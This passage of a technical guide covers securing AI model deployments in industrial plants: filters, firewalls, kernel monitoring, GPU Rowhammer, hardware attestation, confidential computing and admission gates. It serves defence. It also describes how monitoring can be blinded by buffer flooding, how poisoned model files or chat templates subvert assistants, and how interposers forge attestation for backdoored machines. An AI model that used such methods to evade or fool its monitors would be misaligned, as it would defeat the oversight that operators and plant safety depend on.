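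The system-call filter takes the most work. On Linux, the usual tool is seccomp, which checks each call a program makes to the kernel against a list. To build the list, the plant's staff can record every call the server makes while it starts, loads the model, answers the acceptance tests and shuts down. For the first few weeks, the filter should only log the calls it would have refused, because refusing a rare but harmless call, such as one the server makes only when a disk is full, could crash the server. Some inference servers start helper programs while loading, such as a compiler for GPU code, so the rule against starting programs may have to take effect after loading. Seccomp can refuse all attempts to open files, but it can't block a password file while allowing a weights file, so file permissions have to do that.

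A container hides the rest of the machine from the program inside it. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can escape and control the whole machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the attacker would also need a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines. If the plant's server only runs the assistant, there is little else to protect, and a container is probably enough. If the server also stores production records, a virtual machine is worth the extra upkeep.

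Blocking outbound connections would have stopped the reverse shell in the fake Qwen2 model from March. The firewall should be a separate device, since an intruder with administrator rights could change rules stored on the server. It should also block DNS lookups, because attackers can hide stolen data in the names they look up. The vendor's build machines are harder to protect because they need to download from Hugging Face. A list of permitted sites would not have stopped the fake Llama model that JFrog reported, which uploaded stolen passwords to Hugging Face. The vendor could instead use one machine to download models and pass them to the build machines, which would have no internet access.

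None of these controls stops the assistant from writing bad code, because the code leaves the server as ordinary text over a permitted connection. A separate program should therefore limit the model's use of tools by checking each request against fixed rules. It might, for example, let the assistant read 40 named pump and tank values but write to none of them. An instruction in the prompt is no substitute, because a poisoned chat template could override it. CISA also mentions setting read and write permissions for individual data points inside controllers, so a controller could refuse a change even if the checking program failed.

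CISA advises plants not to connect the office login system directly to the one in the control network. Otherwise, attackers could use stolen office passwords to get in. The plant also needs a short-lived, closely logged emergency account so that a login failure never locks operators out of the equipment. The assistant should have no access to that account. In its earlier guidance on AI, CISA says logs should identify the AI separately from people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether an engineer or the assistant changed a project file.

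### What the kernel reports

The plant can watch the server with eBPF, the Linux feature that ModelShield uses to test models before deployment. It lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel, which first checks that they can't crash it. Each time the inference server makes a system call, one of these programs can record the time, the process, the user account, the call and its details. From these records, the plant's staff can see which files the server opened, which addresses it contacted and which programs it started. The records don't include the calculations on the GPU, and staff can't use them to tell whether a pump sequence is safe.

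Ali and Case describe the overhead of eBPF as minimal, but their published timings are for scanning models, not for monitoring a server for months. As a rough guide, if the server made 5,000 recorded calls a second and each took two microseconds to record, monitoring would use about 1% of one processor core. The plant can measure the actual overhead by running its 200 acceptance tasks on the spare machine with monitoring on and off. If the overhead is too high, the plant can record only the rarer calls, such as those that start programs or open connections.

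Some events may never reach the log. The kernel stores records in a buffer until the monitoring program reads them, and it drops new records when the buffer is full. Ali and Case warn that a burst of calls from a running model can fill it. A 64 MB buffer holds about 262,000 records of 256 bytes each. That covers 52 seconds at 5,000 calls a second, but only half a second at 500,000. An attacker could flood the buffer on purpose, so a report of lost records should raise an alarm.

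An attacker who controls the kernel can switch off the monitoring, and Ali and Case exclude such attackers from ModelShield's scope. The server should therefore send its logs to another machine immediately, so that an intruder can't erase the record of what has already happened. CISA recommends pushing logs out of the control network over a path that allows no control in the other direction.

### Alarms and automatic stops

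CISA describes two ways to decide what is normal. Baseline-based detection learns from a period of ordinary operation and flags anything unusual. The learning period has to include every mode of operation, which is difficult for a plant that shuts down once a year. A baseline from two weeks in March would contain no yearly restart, and perhaps no full backup. In specification-based detection, engineers write down the permitted behaviour in advance. This suits the assistant's server because it only reads one folder, writes to one log, uses the GPU and answers four workstations. The plant could start from such a list and use a baseline for things that are hard to specify, such as the normal number of requests per hour.

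A detector that checks each call on its own will produce too many false alarms. At 5,000 calls a second, the server makes 432 million a day, so even one mistake in 10 million calls would mean about 43 false alarms daily. Ali and Case cite an earlier model-testing method that examined suspicious calls without their context, and 84% of the models it flagged were harmless. Alerting on events that should never happen on this server works better.

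| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| twice the usual number of requests in an hour | record it for the weekly review |
| the monitor reports lost records | alarm |
| the server tries to read a file outside its folder | alarm |
| the server tries to contact an unlisted address | the firewall refuses; alarm |
| the server starts a command shell | stop the assistant and raise an alarm |
| the server tries to change the weights or load a driver | stop the assistant and raise an alarm |

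Stopping the process after an alarm may be too late to prevent harm, because a program can read a password and send it out within a few milliseconds. The filter and firewall therefore have to block the action itself. The automatic stop then keeps the intruder from trying something else.

Automatic stops are acceptable here only because no equipment depends on the assistant. CISA warns that blocking can interfere with operators' work or with safety-critical processes if security staff define it too broadly. The rule should apply only to the assistant's process and never disconnect a workstation or a controller. Monitoring software may also affect the warranty on plant equipment, so the plant should get the vendor's agreement before installing it.

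### Corrupted weights in GPU memory

A digest check at start-up doesn't protect the copy of the weights in GPU memory, which may stay there for months. Memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that neighbouring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip, even though the program has no permission to change them.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip memory bits this way on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They flipped eight bits, and a single flip could cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%. The damage depends on which bit flips. In the 16-bit format they used, five bits set the size of the number. Flipping the highest of these from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. Flips in the bits that hold the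 finer digits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The standard protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but three may cause it to make a wrong repair. At the time of the 2025 tests, ECC was enough to stop the attack. It slowed machine-learning tasks by 3 to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

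That is no longer true for some cards. The memory has a built-in defence that tracks heavily used rows, and attackers also read decoy rows so that it tracks those instead. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read the rows that cause bit flips much more often than the decoys. With ECC off, this raised the number of flipped bits per GB from 16 to 114,488 on the same type of card. With ECC on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until it was reset.

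They also used these errors to give a program with ordinary rights administrator rights over the whole computer. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes. Running a model under an ordinary user account therefore gives less protection than it seems to on a computer with such a card, which is another reason to keep the firewall and the logs on other machines.

The attacker still needs to run a program on the GPU. On the plant's server, that would take malicious code in the model package or a flaw in the inference server. In the cloud, another customer sharing the GPU may be an attacker. Lin and colleagues flipped bits on four workstation GPUs, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. They saw no bit flips on the newer GPUs they tested or on those with other types of memory, though a better attack might cause them.

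According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), NVIDIA now advises customers to combine ECC with an IOMMU, a hardware function that limits which parts of the computer's main memory the card can reach. It also recommends watching the card's error counts and restricting untrusted programs. The plant should treat a sudden rise in corrected errors as a possible attack and respond early, because Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors. The count of uncorrectable errors also leaves out errors that ECC repairs wrongly.

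ECC is worth its overhead even if nobody attacks the plant, because radiation can also flip bits. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* used neutron beams to study these errors, a growing share of which affect several bits at once. As an extra check, the server could answer ten fixed requests every night, with randomness turned off, and compare the answers with stored copies. If they differ, the server can reload the weights from the read-only disk in about two minutes. Ten requests can't reveal every changed weight, so the plant could also recompute the digest of the weights in GPU memory, as Sentry does.

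### Falling back to conventional control

The plant can manage without the assistant, but a predictive model that balances loads between pumps needs a fallback. If the model stops suddenly, the controller may keep using an old setting while conditions change. CISA's AI guidance tells operators to make sure such a process can return to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends setting thresholds in advance for when to stop using the AI.

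One way to isolate a running model is to let it suggest settings that the controller checks before applying. Suppose the model sends a timestamped pump speed every ten seconds. The controller accepts a speed only if it lies between 40% and 80% of the maximum and differs from the last one by no more than 2 percentage points. If no valid speed arrives for 30 seconds, the controller moves gradually to a fixed rule based on the tank level. It would respond the same way to a crashed model, a cut cable or a deliberate stop, so it would not have to detect an attack. The independent safety trips stay outside this arrangement, so the model can't affect them.

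The plant has to test the fallback, ideally on the simulator after every change and on the real pumps at each yearly shutdown. Operators also need practice. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it.

### Sending data out and approving changes

CISA recommends that control networks push data out and accept as few incoming connections as possible. A predictive-maintenance model can work this way because it needs only sensor readings. The plant could send the readings to a server on the business network through a data diode, a device whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. Someone who took over that server could give false maintenance advice, but could not use the connection to reach a controller. The diode also blocks confirmations of receipt, so the sender should number its messages to let the server detect missing ones.

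In CISA's example of monitoring a read-only system like this, software compares the model's predicted equipment downtime with the usual range and flags outliers, and operators see the results on their normal screens. If a model that usually recommends two or three repairs a month suddenly recommends thirty, the maintenance team should check the model before ordering parts.

The code assistant can't work through a one-way diode because engineers need its answers. Its server has to sit beside the workstations, and its protection depends on the firewall and human approval. CISA advises against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved. It also suggests requiring a second proof of identity for changes to the logic of critical controllers, and notes that plants often use physical access as that proof. Many controllers have a key switch that blocks new programs, so the plant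 can require an engineer to turn the key at the cabinet. This takes a few minutes per change and works even if an intruder has the engineer's password.

Approval gives little protection if the engineer grants it without checking the change. The review screen should show which lines differ from the running program, whether any safety function has changed, and how the new version performed in the simulator. A tired engineer may still approve a bad change, so the controller's own limits stay in force after approval.

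### A break-in on the assistant's server

CISA recommends deciding in advance who may disconnect which systems, and practising the plan at least once a year. In its examples, the right response depends on which system is affected. If attackers reach the safety network, it may be best to shut the plant down, because losing production is better than risking an accident. If they reach only a disconnected engineering workstation, the plant may be able to keep running.

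Suppose the assistant's process tries to open a command shell. The filter blocks the attempt, the monitor stops the process, and the shift supervisor gets an alarm. The controllers run their own programs, so nothing changes on the plant floor. Security staff copy the server's memory and disk before anyone restarts it, because a restart would erase evidence.

Finding out what the assistant wrote before the alarm is more urgent. The plant's log lists every program the assistant produced and who approved each one. Engineers compare those programs with what is now running in the controllers and retest the ones with safety functions in the simulator. If a program has lost a cut-off, they restore the previous version at the next safe moment, with the process engineers present. They also check the four workstations, because a compromised server could have attacked them through its replies.

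The assistant can stay off for weeks. Before reinstalling it from the archive, the plant should ask the vendor whether the fault was in the model package or the inference server, because the archived copy may have the same fault.

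## Proving what is running with hardware attestation

The chemical plant's technician checks the vendor's signature in March, but the assistant's server may then run for months, and the March check is no evidence of what it has loaded since. Repeating the check on the server helps only if the server hasn't been compromised, because malware with administrator rights can make the checking program print any result. The attacker may also be an insider. *Sentry* cites an intern who sabotaged AI models inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Hardware attestation takes its evidence from a security chip or processor, which is much harder to tamper with than a program.

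### Measured boot

A server starts in stages. Its firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, which loads the operating system, which starts the inference server. In measured boot, each stage computes the digest of the next stage before starting it and sends this digest, called a measurement, to a security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

The TPM keeps measurements in registers that software can't simply overwrite. Software can only extend a register, which combines the old value *r* with a new measurement *m*:

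*r′* = H(*r* ‖ *m*)

H is a hash function, and ‖ again means "followed by". The register goes back to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

As a toy version, let H double the old value and add the measurement. If the firmware, bootloader and operating system have measurements 5, 7 and 3, the register goes from 0 to 5, then 17, then 37. A tampered bootloader with measurement 8 would give 5, 18 and 39. In this version, the bootloader could hide the tampering by reporting a false measurement of 1 for the operating system, since 2 × 18 + 1 is also 37. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find a false measurement that restores the expected value.

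No earlier code can measure the first code that runs, so manufacturers put it where ordinary software can't rewrite it. Measured boot only keeps a record of what starts, so the plant can also use secure boot, which refuses to start programs that lack an approved signature.

### Remote attestation

A second computer, the verifier, then asks the server for its record.

| Step | What happens at the plant | What could go wrong without it |
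|---|---|---|
| Measure | each stage hashes the next | a changed program would leave no trace |
| Extend | the TPM adds each measurement to a register | malware could erase an earlier measurement |
| Challenge | the verifier sends a new random number | an attacker could resend a report from before the break-in |
| Sign | the TPM signs the registers and the random number with a key that stays in the chip | malware could invent a report |
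| Compare | the verifier checks the signature and the random number, then compares the registers with reference values | a genuine report about malicious software would pass |

The server also sends a log of the individual measurements. The verifier repeats the extend calculation on the log. If the result matches the signed register, the verifier can tell from the log which program changed.

In an isolated plant, the verifier has to be inside the control network. *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023) describes checking reports from Intel's protected environments either through an Intel service or on a local system built with Intel's software. The plant needs the local system, and a technician has to bring in Intel's certificates on a drive.

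Keeping the reference values current probably takes the most work. A firmware update changes the registers, so the plant should install the update on its spare machine first, record the new values and give them to the verifier before the yearly stop. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) refers to a free tool, `sev-snp-measure`, that computes the expected value in advance for AMD's protected virtual machines.

### Adding the model to the measurements

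Basic measured boot ends with the operating system. To cover the model, the loader computes the package's root digest and extends a register with it just before loading the model. In the toy example, the genuine file with digest 29 changes the register from 37 to 103, while the altered file with digest 31 changes it to 105. The verifier can calculate the expected value from the vendor's signed root digest.

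This works only if the loader is trustworthy, so the record has to include the loader. Linux can measure each program before it runs, including the inference server and its libraries.

The measurements cover only what the server loaded, so if an attacker later exploits a flaw in the running inference server, the registers stay the same and the next report still looks clean. Sentry's check of the weights in GPU memory would narrow this gap, and Gan and Ghodsi suggest running it inside a protected environment on the GPU so that it no longer depends on a secure machine. *PAL*M* (2026) describes attesting to properties of large models, as well as their identity, on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. It assumes that both chips are trustworthy and that nobody has physically swapped the GPU.

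### Encrypted memory and keys with conditions

Measured boot leaves the weights readable in the server's memory, but confidential computing encrypts them there. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a whole virtual machine with keys that the rest of the computer, including the hypervisor, cannot access. NVIDIA's version extends this protection to the GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts data travelling from the processor to the GPU, but does not encrypt it in the GPU's own memory or on direct links between GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts both.

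Attestation lets a vendor release a key only to an approved configuration. Suppose the vendor encrypts its adapter before delivery and keeps the key on a separate key server. When the virtual machine starts, it sends a signed report and requests the key. The key server releases the key only if the report matches the approved software, so a machine with a modified inference server cannot obtain it. The key is sent in a form that only the requesting virtual machine can open.

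Who benefits from encryption depends on who owns the machine. On the plant's own server, encryption mainly protects the vendor, because the plant could otherwise copy the adapter. The plant gains little, and its staff can't scan encrypted weights. An isolated server also can't reach the vendor's key server, so the plant needs a local one. If the vendor went out of business and the key were lost, the assistant might never restart.

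A plant that uses a cloud assistant, such as the one Siemens offers for TIA Portal, could use confidential computing to confirm what software will receive its controller programs before sending them. It would still need to know what the approved software does, since a program that logs every request can pass attestation. For a server in the plant's own control room, measured boot provides most of what the plant needs.

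### What encryption costs in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) does the same on an older GPU.

| Workload | Hardware | Cost in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, tuned software | one B200 | under 1% |
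| Answering requests, tuned software | four B200s | about 1.5% |
| Answering requests, tuned software | eight B200s | about 3% |
| Answering requests, one server program as shipped | one B200 | 35–39% |
| Training | eight B200s | 10–13% |
| Mistral-7B, ten requests a second | one H100 | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, five requests a second | one H100 | 17.5% |

(Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% for the last two rows because they divide the difference by the slower speed. The table divides by the normal speed.)

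The wide range on a single B200 comes from how the software sends work to the GPU. Each command takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In a test with 181 commands for each step of text generation, the time per step rose from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled all the commands into one, it rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software, so the company has an interest in reporting low overhead. But they also published the results with high overhead and explained how to reproduce the better ones.

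A plant with four engineers sends few requests at once, which tends to make the overhead higher. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on an H200 that the overhead was high for short inputs and small batches and fell as they grew. The delay would still hardly matter. Wang and colleagues measured 21 to 27% longer response times at a fixed request rate, so a ten-second answer would take about 12 to 13 seconds. Encrypted transfers to the GPU ran at about 10 GB a second, so transferring the 16 GB base model would take less than two seconds. Asad and Grunseid did not measure attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine.

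### Attacks on protected memory

Since 2025, several research teams have broken these protections with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | under €50 | read and changed protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | under $1,000, second-hand | extracted an Intel attestation key and signed false reports |
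| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 in parts | took control of protected memory and forged attestation on Intel TDX |

The figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

The attacks exploit two weaknesses in how server processors encrypt memory. First, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can learn to recognise particular values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that Intel's older protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave this up to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB.

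The second weakness is that the processor can't detect when the encrypted data it reads is out of date. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, blocked chosen memory writes, so the processor kept using old data that still decrypted correctly. They used this to give a backdoored virtual machine the launch measurement of a legitimate one, and it passed attestation. Asad and Grunseid assume that their hardware detects replayed memory, but *DDRop* shows that it does not fully do so.

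TEE.fail and DDRop require both an interposer and control of the server's operating system or hypervisor. Installing the interposer for TEE.fail takes only minutes. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 15.

*Hello Again* (2026) describes a related attack on ordinary Intel and AMD PCs, in which an interposer on the firmware flash chip defeats rollback protection. A plant that relies on a hardware counter to block old model releases should therefore also lock the cabinet that houses the computer.

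### What the manufacturers say

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside their products' security guarantees. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no fix for TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position on the earlier attacks. Intel (2025) recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode stops attackers from using DDRop to tamper with other customers' virtual machines, but that attackers can still forge the attestation of their own virtual machines.

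The exclusions are easy to miss. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all promote secure enclaves for remote servers at the edge of a network, where physical access is a leading threat. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption in processors already in use, so a server bought today will probably keep its weakness to physical attacks until the plant replaces it.

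### Attacks without physical access

Some recent attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can read and change memory protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to read data from AMD's protected virtual machines. An intruder on a plant's network could use either attack after gaining control of the host computer.

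*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting the secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Someone with that secret could sign an attestation report showing up-to-date firmware on a machine running something else.

Attestation is also more reliable for showing what software is running than where it is running. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes attacks in which a client checks a legitimate server but ends up sending its data to a compromised one. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer.

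The plant can reduce this risk by recording each server's attestation key at installation and rejecting reports signed with any other key, including one stolen from a machine elsewhere. A fixed connection between the server and the verifier also makes the traffic harder to divert.

### A guarded plant and an unattended pumping station

Physical attacks are a minor concern for the chemical plant. An attacker would need to get past the guards, open the server and control its operating system. Someone who can do all that has simpler ways to cause harm, such as changing a controller program at an engineering workstation. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a vendor that relies on encryption to keep its weights secret, because the server's owner has the time and access to open it.

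A cloud data centre also has guards, and *TEE Anchor* accepts that they make physical attacks harder. The remaining risk comes from people with a reason to be there. De Meulemeester and colleagues list dishonest technicians, tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government.

An intruder at an unattended pumping station may have an hour alone with the equipment. An attacker who only wants to stop the pumps that night can break them. A memory interposer is useful to one who wants to stay hidden, because the control room could go on receiving clean attestation reports while the server gave false maintenance forecasts. The operator should therefore fit a door alarm and, after any unexplained opening or restart, distrust the reports until someone has inspected the memory slots.

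Each site should also have its own keys. Chuang and colleagues attacked a blockchain system in which every machine held the same master key, so extracting it from one machine exposed the whole network. A water company that gave all its stations one key would have the same weakness.

### Industrial devices and older equipment

Support for attestation varies, and a device can contain a TPM but no software that uses it. The plant should ask the supplier to produce a signed report from the exact device model on offer.

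| Equipment | What it can usually prove |
|---|---|
| Industrial PC with a TPM 2.0 chip | its firmware and operating system, and the model with extra software |
| Server with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP enabled | the software that started in an encrypted virtual machine |
| Such a server with a supported NVIDIA data-centre GPU | also the GPU's firmware and security settings |
| Older controller or PC without a security chip | nothing |

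Many recent industrial PCs have a TPM because the ordinary edition of Windows 11 requires one. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems* carries AMD's 12 November 2026 announcement of edge AI chips with stronger physical protection, which will not start if someone removes or tampers with a protective layer. The chips also support the post-quantum signatures ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. Manufacturers can design a device around the standard version now and switch to the protected one later. The layer protects the chip itself, whereas DDRop works on the connection to the memory.

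For a computer without a security chip, the best substitute is a check that doesn't rely on its installed software. At the yearly stop, the technician can start the computer from a trusted USB drive and hash the model package. Malware on the disk isn't running then, so it can't falsify the result, although malware in the firmware still could. Between stops, the computer can fetch a fresh copy of the package from a read-only server each time it starts, which removes any change an intruder made to the old copy.

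An old controller is best left as it is. The plant can run the predictive model on a newer computer that supports attestation, and let the controller accept settings only from that computer and only within the controller's own fixed limits. If attestation fails, the connection closes and the controller falls back to its conventional rule.

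## How the controls fit into a DevSecOps pipeline

Hardware attestation compares a running server with reference values, which are useful only if someone has already tested the package, signed it and recorded its digest. A DevSecOps pipeline arranges these steps in sequence so that each stage leaves a record that a later stage can check.

### A check at every stage

The table applies the controls to the running example. Most of the controls have a counterpart in ordinary software, so a vendor with a working software pipeline can extend it to models.

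| Stage | Check on the model | Ordinary-software counterpart | Evidence produced | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | set the permitted formats, licences and signers, and the rules for stopping a model | security requirements | written policy | vendor and plant |
| Acquire | compare the digest with the producer's, verify any signature, scan | vetting an outside library | download record, scan report | vendor |
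| Build | train the adapter from inputs pinned by digest | compiling on a controlled server | provenance statement, AIBOM | vendor |
| Test | run control tasks and simulated faults | regression tests | signed results tied to the root digest | vendor, then plant |
| Release | sign the complete package | code signing | manifest and signature | vendor |
| Deploy | check signatures and records, then ask an engineer to approve | checking a signed installer | gate's log, approval record | plant |
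| Operate | monitor the server and repeat fixed requests | server monitoring | logs, attestation reports | plant |
| Respond | trace a bad digest to every site | tracing a flawed library | list of affected sites, incident record | vendor and plant |

The main difference from ordinary software is at the test stage. A reviewer can't judge changed weights by reading them, so the tests have to catch some of the problems that a code review would otherwise catch.

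### What the NIST and IEC documents cover

The US standards agency's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) lists recommended practices for software makers. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the framework to AI and recommends verifying the integrity, provenance and security of any model obtained from someone else, including its adapters and configuration. It also recommends that developers scan and test the model before use, publish digests or signatures with each release, and test again after retraining.

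Booth and colleagues give each task a priority. Checking acquired components is high priority, sharing provenance records is medium, and archiving each release with its supporting data is low. They describe these ratings as a starting point, and a plant has good reason to raise the priority of archiving because it may need to reinstall an archived package years later.

The document covers developing models and building them into other software, but not deployment or operation. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (preliminary draft, December 2025) covers managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems more generally. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) also recommends assessing risks all the way from acquiring data to deploying the model.

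The underlying framework is changing too. NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) is a draft that adds two practices, one for continuous improvement and one for robust and reliable updates. The second matters to a plant because a failed update there can be as disruptive as an attack. NIST planned to finish the draft by 31 March 2026, but in May its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 as final. A vendor that claims to follow the SSDF should therefore say which version it means.

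IEC 62443-4-1 is the international standard for developing industrial control products securely. It has eight practices, which fit the stages fairly well:

- Plan: security management, security requirements and secure design.
- Acquire and build: secure implementation, together with the security management rules for components from other suppliers.
- Test: security verification and validation.
- Release: guidelines that tell the customer how to install and run the product safely.
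- Respond: handling reported security problems and managing updates.

The standard applies to the vendor, while other parts of the IEC 62443 series cover the plant's operations. The 2018 edition has no requirements specific to AI models, so a certificate under it doesn't show that the vendor checked its base model. The vendor can close this gap by treating the base model as an externally supplied component and the fine-tuning job as part of its build.

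### An internal registry

The first enforcement point is an internal registry, where the company stores approved models. Developers and servers get models from this registry and cannot access public hubs directly.

At the vendor, a download machine fetches the 16 GB base model at an exact revision and places it in a quarantine area that the build machines cannot read. Automatic checks compute its digest, compare it with the value on the producer's own site, verify any signature and scan the files. If everything passes, a separate account copies the model to the approved area. A model that fails a check or lacks evidence stays in quarantine until a person decides what to do with it. The chemical plant can run a smaller version of this process on its transfer station, where the technician unloads the vendor's drive.

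Government guidance supports the quarantine step, at least for data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), by security agencies from several countries, advises organisations to quarantine and test AI data before using it internally. It also recommends performance tests to check that models behave as expected.

The registry also pins each model by digest. Anyone with the right permission can move a label such as `pump-assistant:latest` to a different package. A request by digest can only return the exact files that the company approved, or an error.

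One package can have several digests. Many companies store models in container registries by wrapping the model's files in a container image. The image has its own digest, which differs from the root digest in the vendor's signature. Compressing the same files differently can change the image digest without changing the root digest. The registry should store both digests, because a later search for one of them could otherwise miss the model.

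If the vendor puts the base weights in a separate layer of the image, the registry stores that layer once for all the releases that use it, so each new release takes up little extra storage. Ten releases that share one base model need about 17 GB, compared with about 161 GB for ten complete packages.

### When attackers reach the registry

A model registry is a target because one altered model can reach every machine that downloads it. In July 2026, attackers compromised part of Hugging Face's production systems and gained access to some internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reports that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the platform), and that it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. The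 company advised users to replace their access tokens.

The public models were therefore probably unaffected, though finding no evidence of tampering does not prove that none took place. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about the company's later report. The report found no unauthorised code changes or packages in the company's software supply chain, but this does not show that the attackers lacked the access to publish a package.

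A vendor that recorded the digest of its base model before July can check whether the model was altered by downloading it again and comparing digests. If the vendor first downloaded the model during the attack, it needs a digest from a source other than the hub, such as the producer's own site.

The vendor's internal registry needs protection for the same reason. Booth and colleagues recommend giving each user and program only the access it needs and continuously monitoring changes to models in the registry. The vendor could let build machines read approved models but not write them, and require two people to approve each new one. The signing key should be on another machine, so that someone who takes over the registry can delete packages or offer old ones but cannot sign an altered one.

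### An admission gate that refused a signed model

The second enforcement point is the admission gate, which checks a model just before it starts. The registry controls which models enter the company, but the gate also catches models that reached a server another way, such as on an engineer's USB drive.

Many companies run their containers with Kubernetes, which manages a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes can pass every request to start a program to a policy tool, which allows or refuses it. One such tool, Kyverno, has a type of rule that checks signatures and attestations on container images (*ImageValidatingPolicy*). In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) used this type of rule on 3 November to demonstrate a gate for AI models.

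The cluster had no outside connection, much like a plant's control network. One signed file contained everything it needed, including 16 labelled container images, the gate's settings and all the signatures. The model weights were also in container images, which the cluster mounted as read-only storage for a program.

When someone asks to start a program with a model attached, the gate first checks that the weights are in the internal registry and that the request identifies them by digest. It then checks that they are signed with the site operator's key. Mikhalev describes these two rules as the usual policy for model weights, but a model signed by mistake would satisfy both.

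The gate then looks for an AIBOM signed with the same key. It verifies this signature before reading the contents, so a model with no AIBOM gets a clear refusal instead of a technical error. Finally, it reads the licence in the model's AIBOM entry. The site allows only Apache 2.0 and MIT. The gate refused one test model with a valid signature and a valid AIBOM because the AIBOM listed its licence as GPL version 3 only.

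Mikhalev runs seven test programs through the gate every day and after every change. The gate should allow one to start and block the other six, each for a particular reason. The six include a model with no signature, one signed by an unknown party and one without an AIBOM. This practice is worth copying because a gate that had stopped checking would still admit every genuine model, and nobody would notice the failure without tests like these.

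The published rules have some gaps that a plant should close before using them:

- The licence rule is satisfied if any one model in the AIBOM has a permitted licence. The vendor's AIBOM lists a base model and an adapter, so a forbidden licence on one could slip through. The rule should require a permitted licence for every model listed.
- The rules apply to weights attached as storage. They do not examine weights that are built into the program's own container or that the program downloads after starting. The plant needs a firewall to stop such downloads and a separate rule for built-in weights.
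- The same key signs the weights and the AIBOM, so a careless operator could approve a model along with a wrong licence entry. If the vendor signed the AIBOM and the plant signed the package, two organisations would have to make the mistake.

The isolation was not perfect either. Until 20 October, programs in the cluster could still send data out through DNS lookups.

The gate could check safety records in the same way as licences. For example, the chemical plant could refuse any package without signed pump-control test results that match the package's root digest. This check would verify that the record exists and who signed it, but not whether the tests were adequate.

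The technique is better established for ordinary software. Alauda's *License Compliance Verification* describes refusing containers based on the licences in their bills of materials. The University of Münster's *Image Validation* guide shows a cluster refusing unsigned containers while its connection to Sigstore's servers is blocked. The university skips the transparency-log check and verifies signatures with a local public key, which would also work in an isolated plant. According to the June 2026 DevConf.CZ talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, people routinely sign and verify containers but almost never models. The talk's pipeline includes the tool from Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, which checks model signatures inside a cluster.

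A plant with one assistant server can make the same checks without Kubernetes. A short start-up program can run them before it launches the inference server, as long as the account that runs the model cannot edit that program.

Either kind of gate can also cause an outage. If the plant tightened its licence list in April and a power cut restarted the server in June, the gate would refuse a model that had worked for months. Before enforcing a new rule, the plant should test it against every installed model in a mode that only records what the rule would have refused. The plant also has to decide what happens if the gate crashes. The code assistant can stay off until someone repairs the gate, but a model that balances loads needs the conventional fallback rule.

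### Where a plant departs from DevSecOps habit

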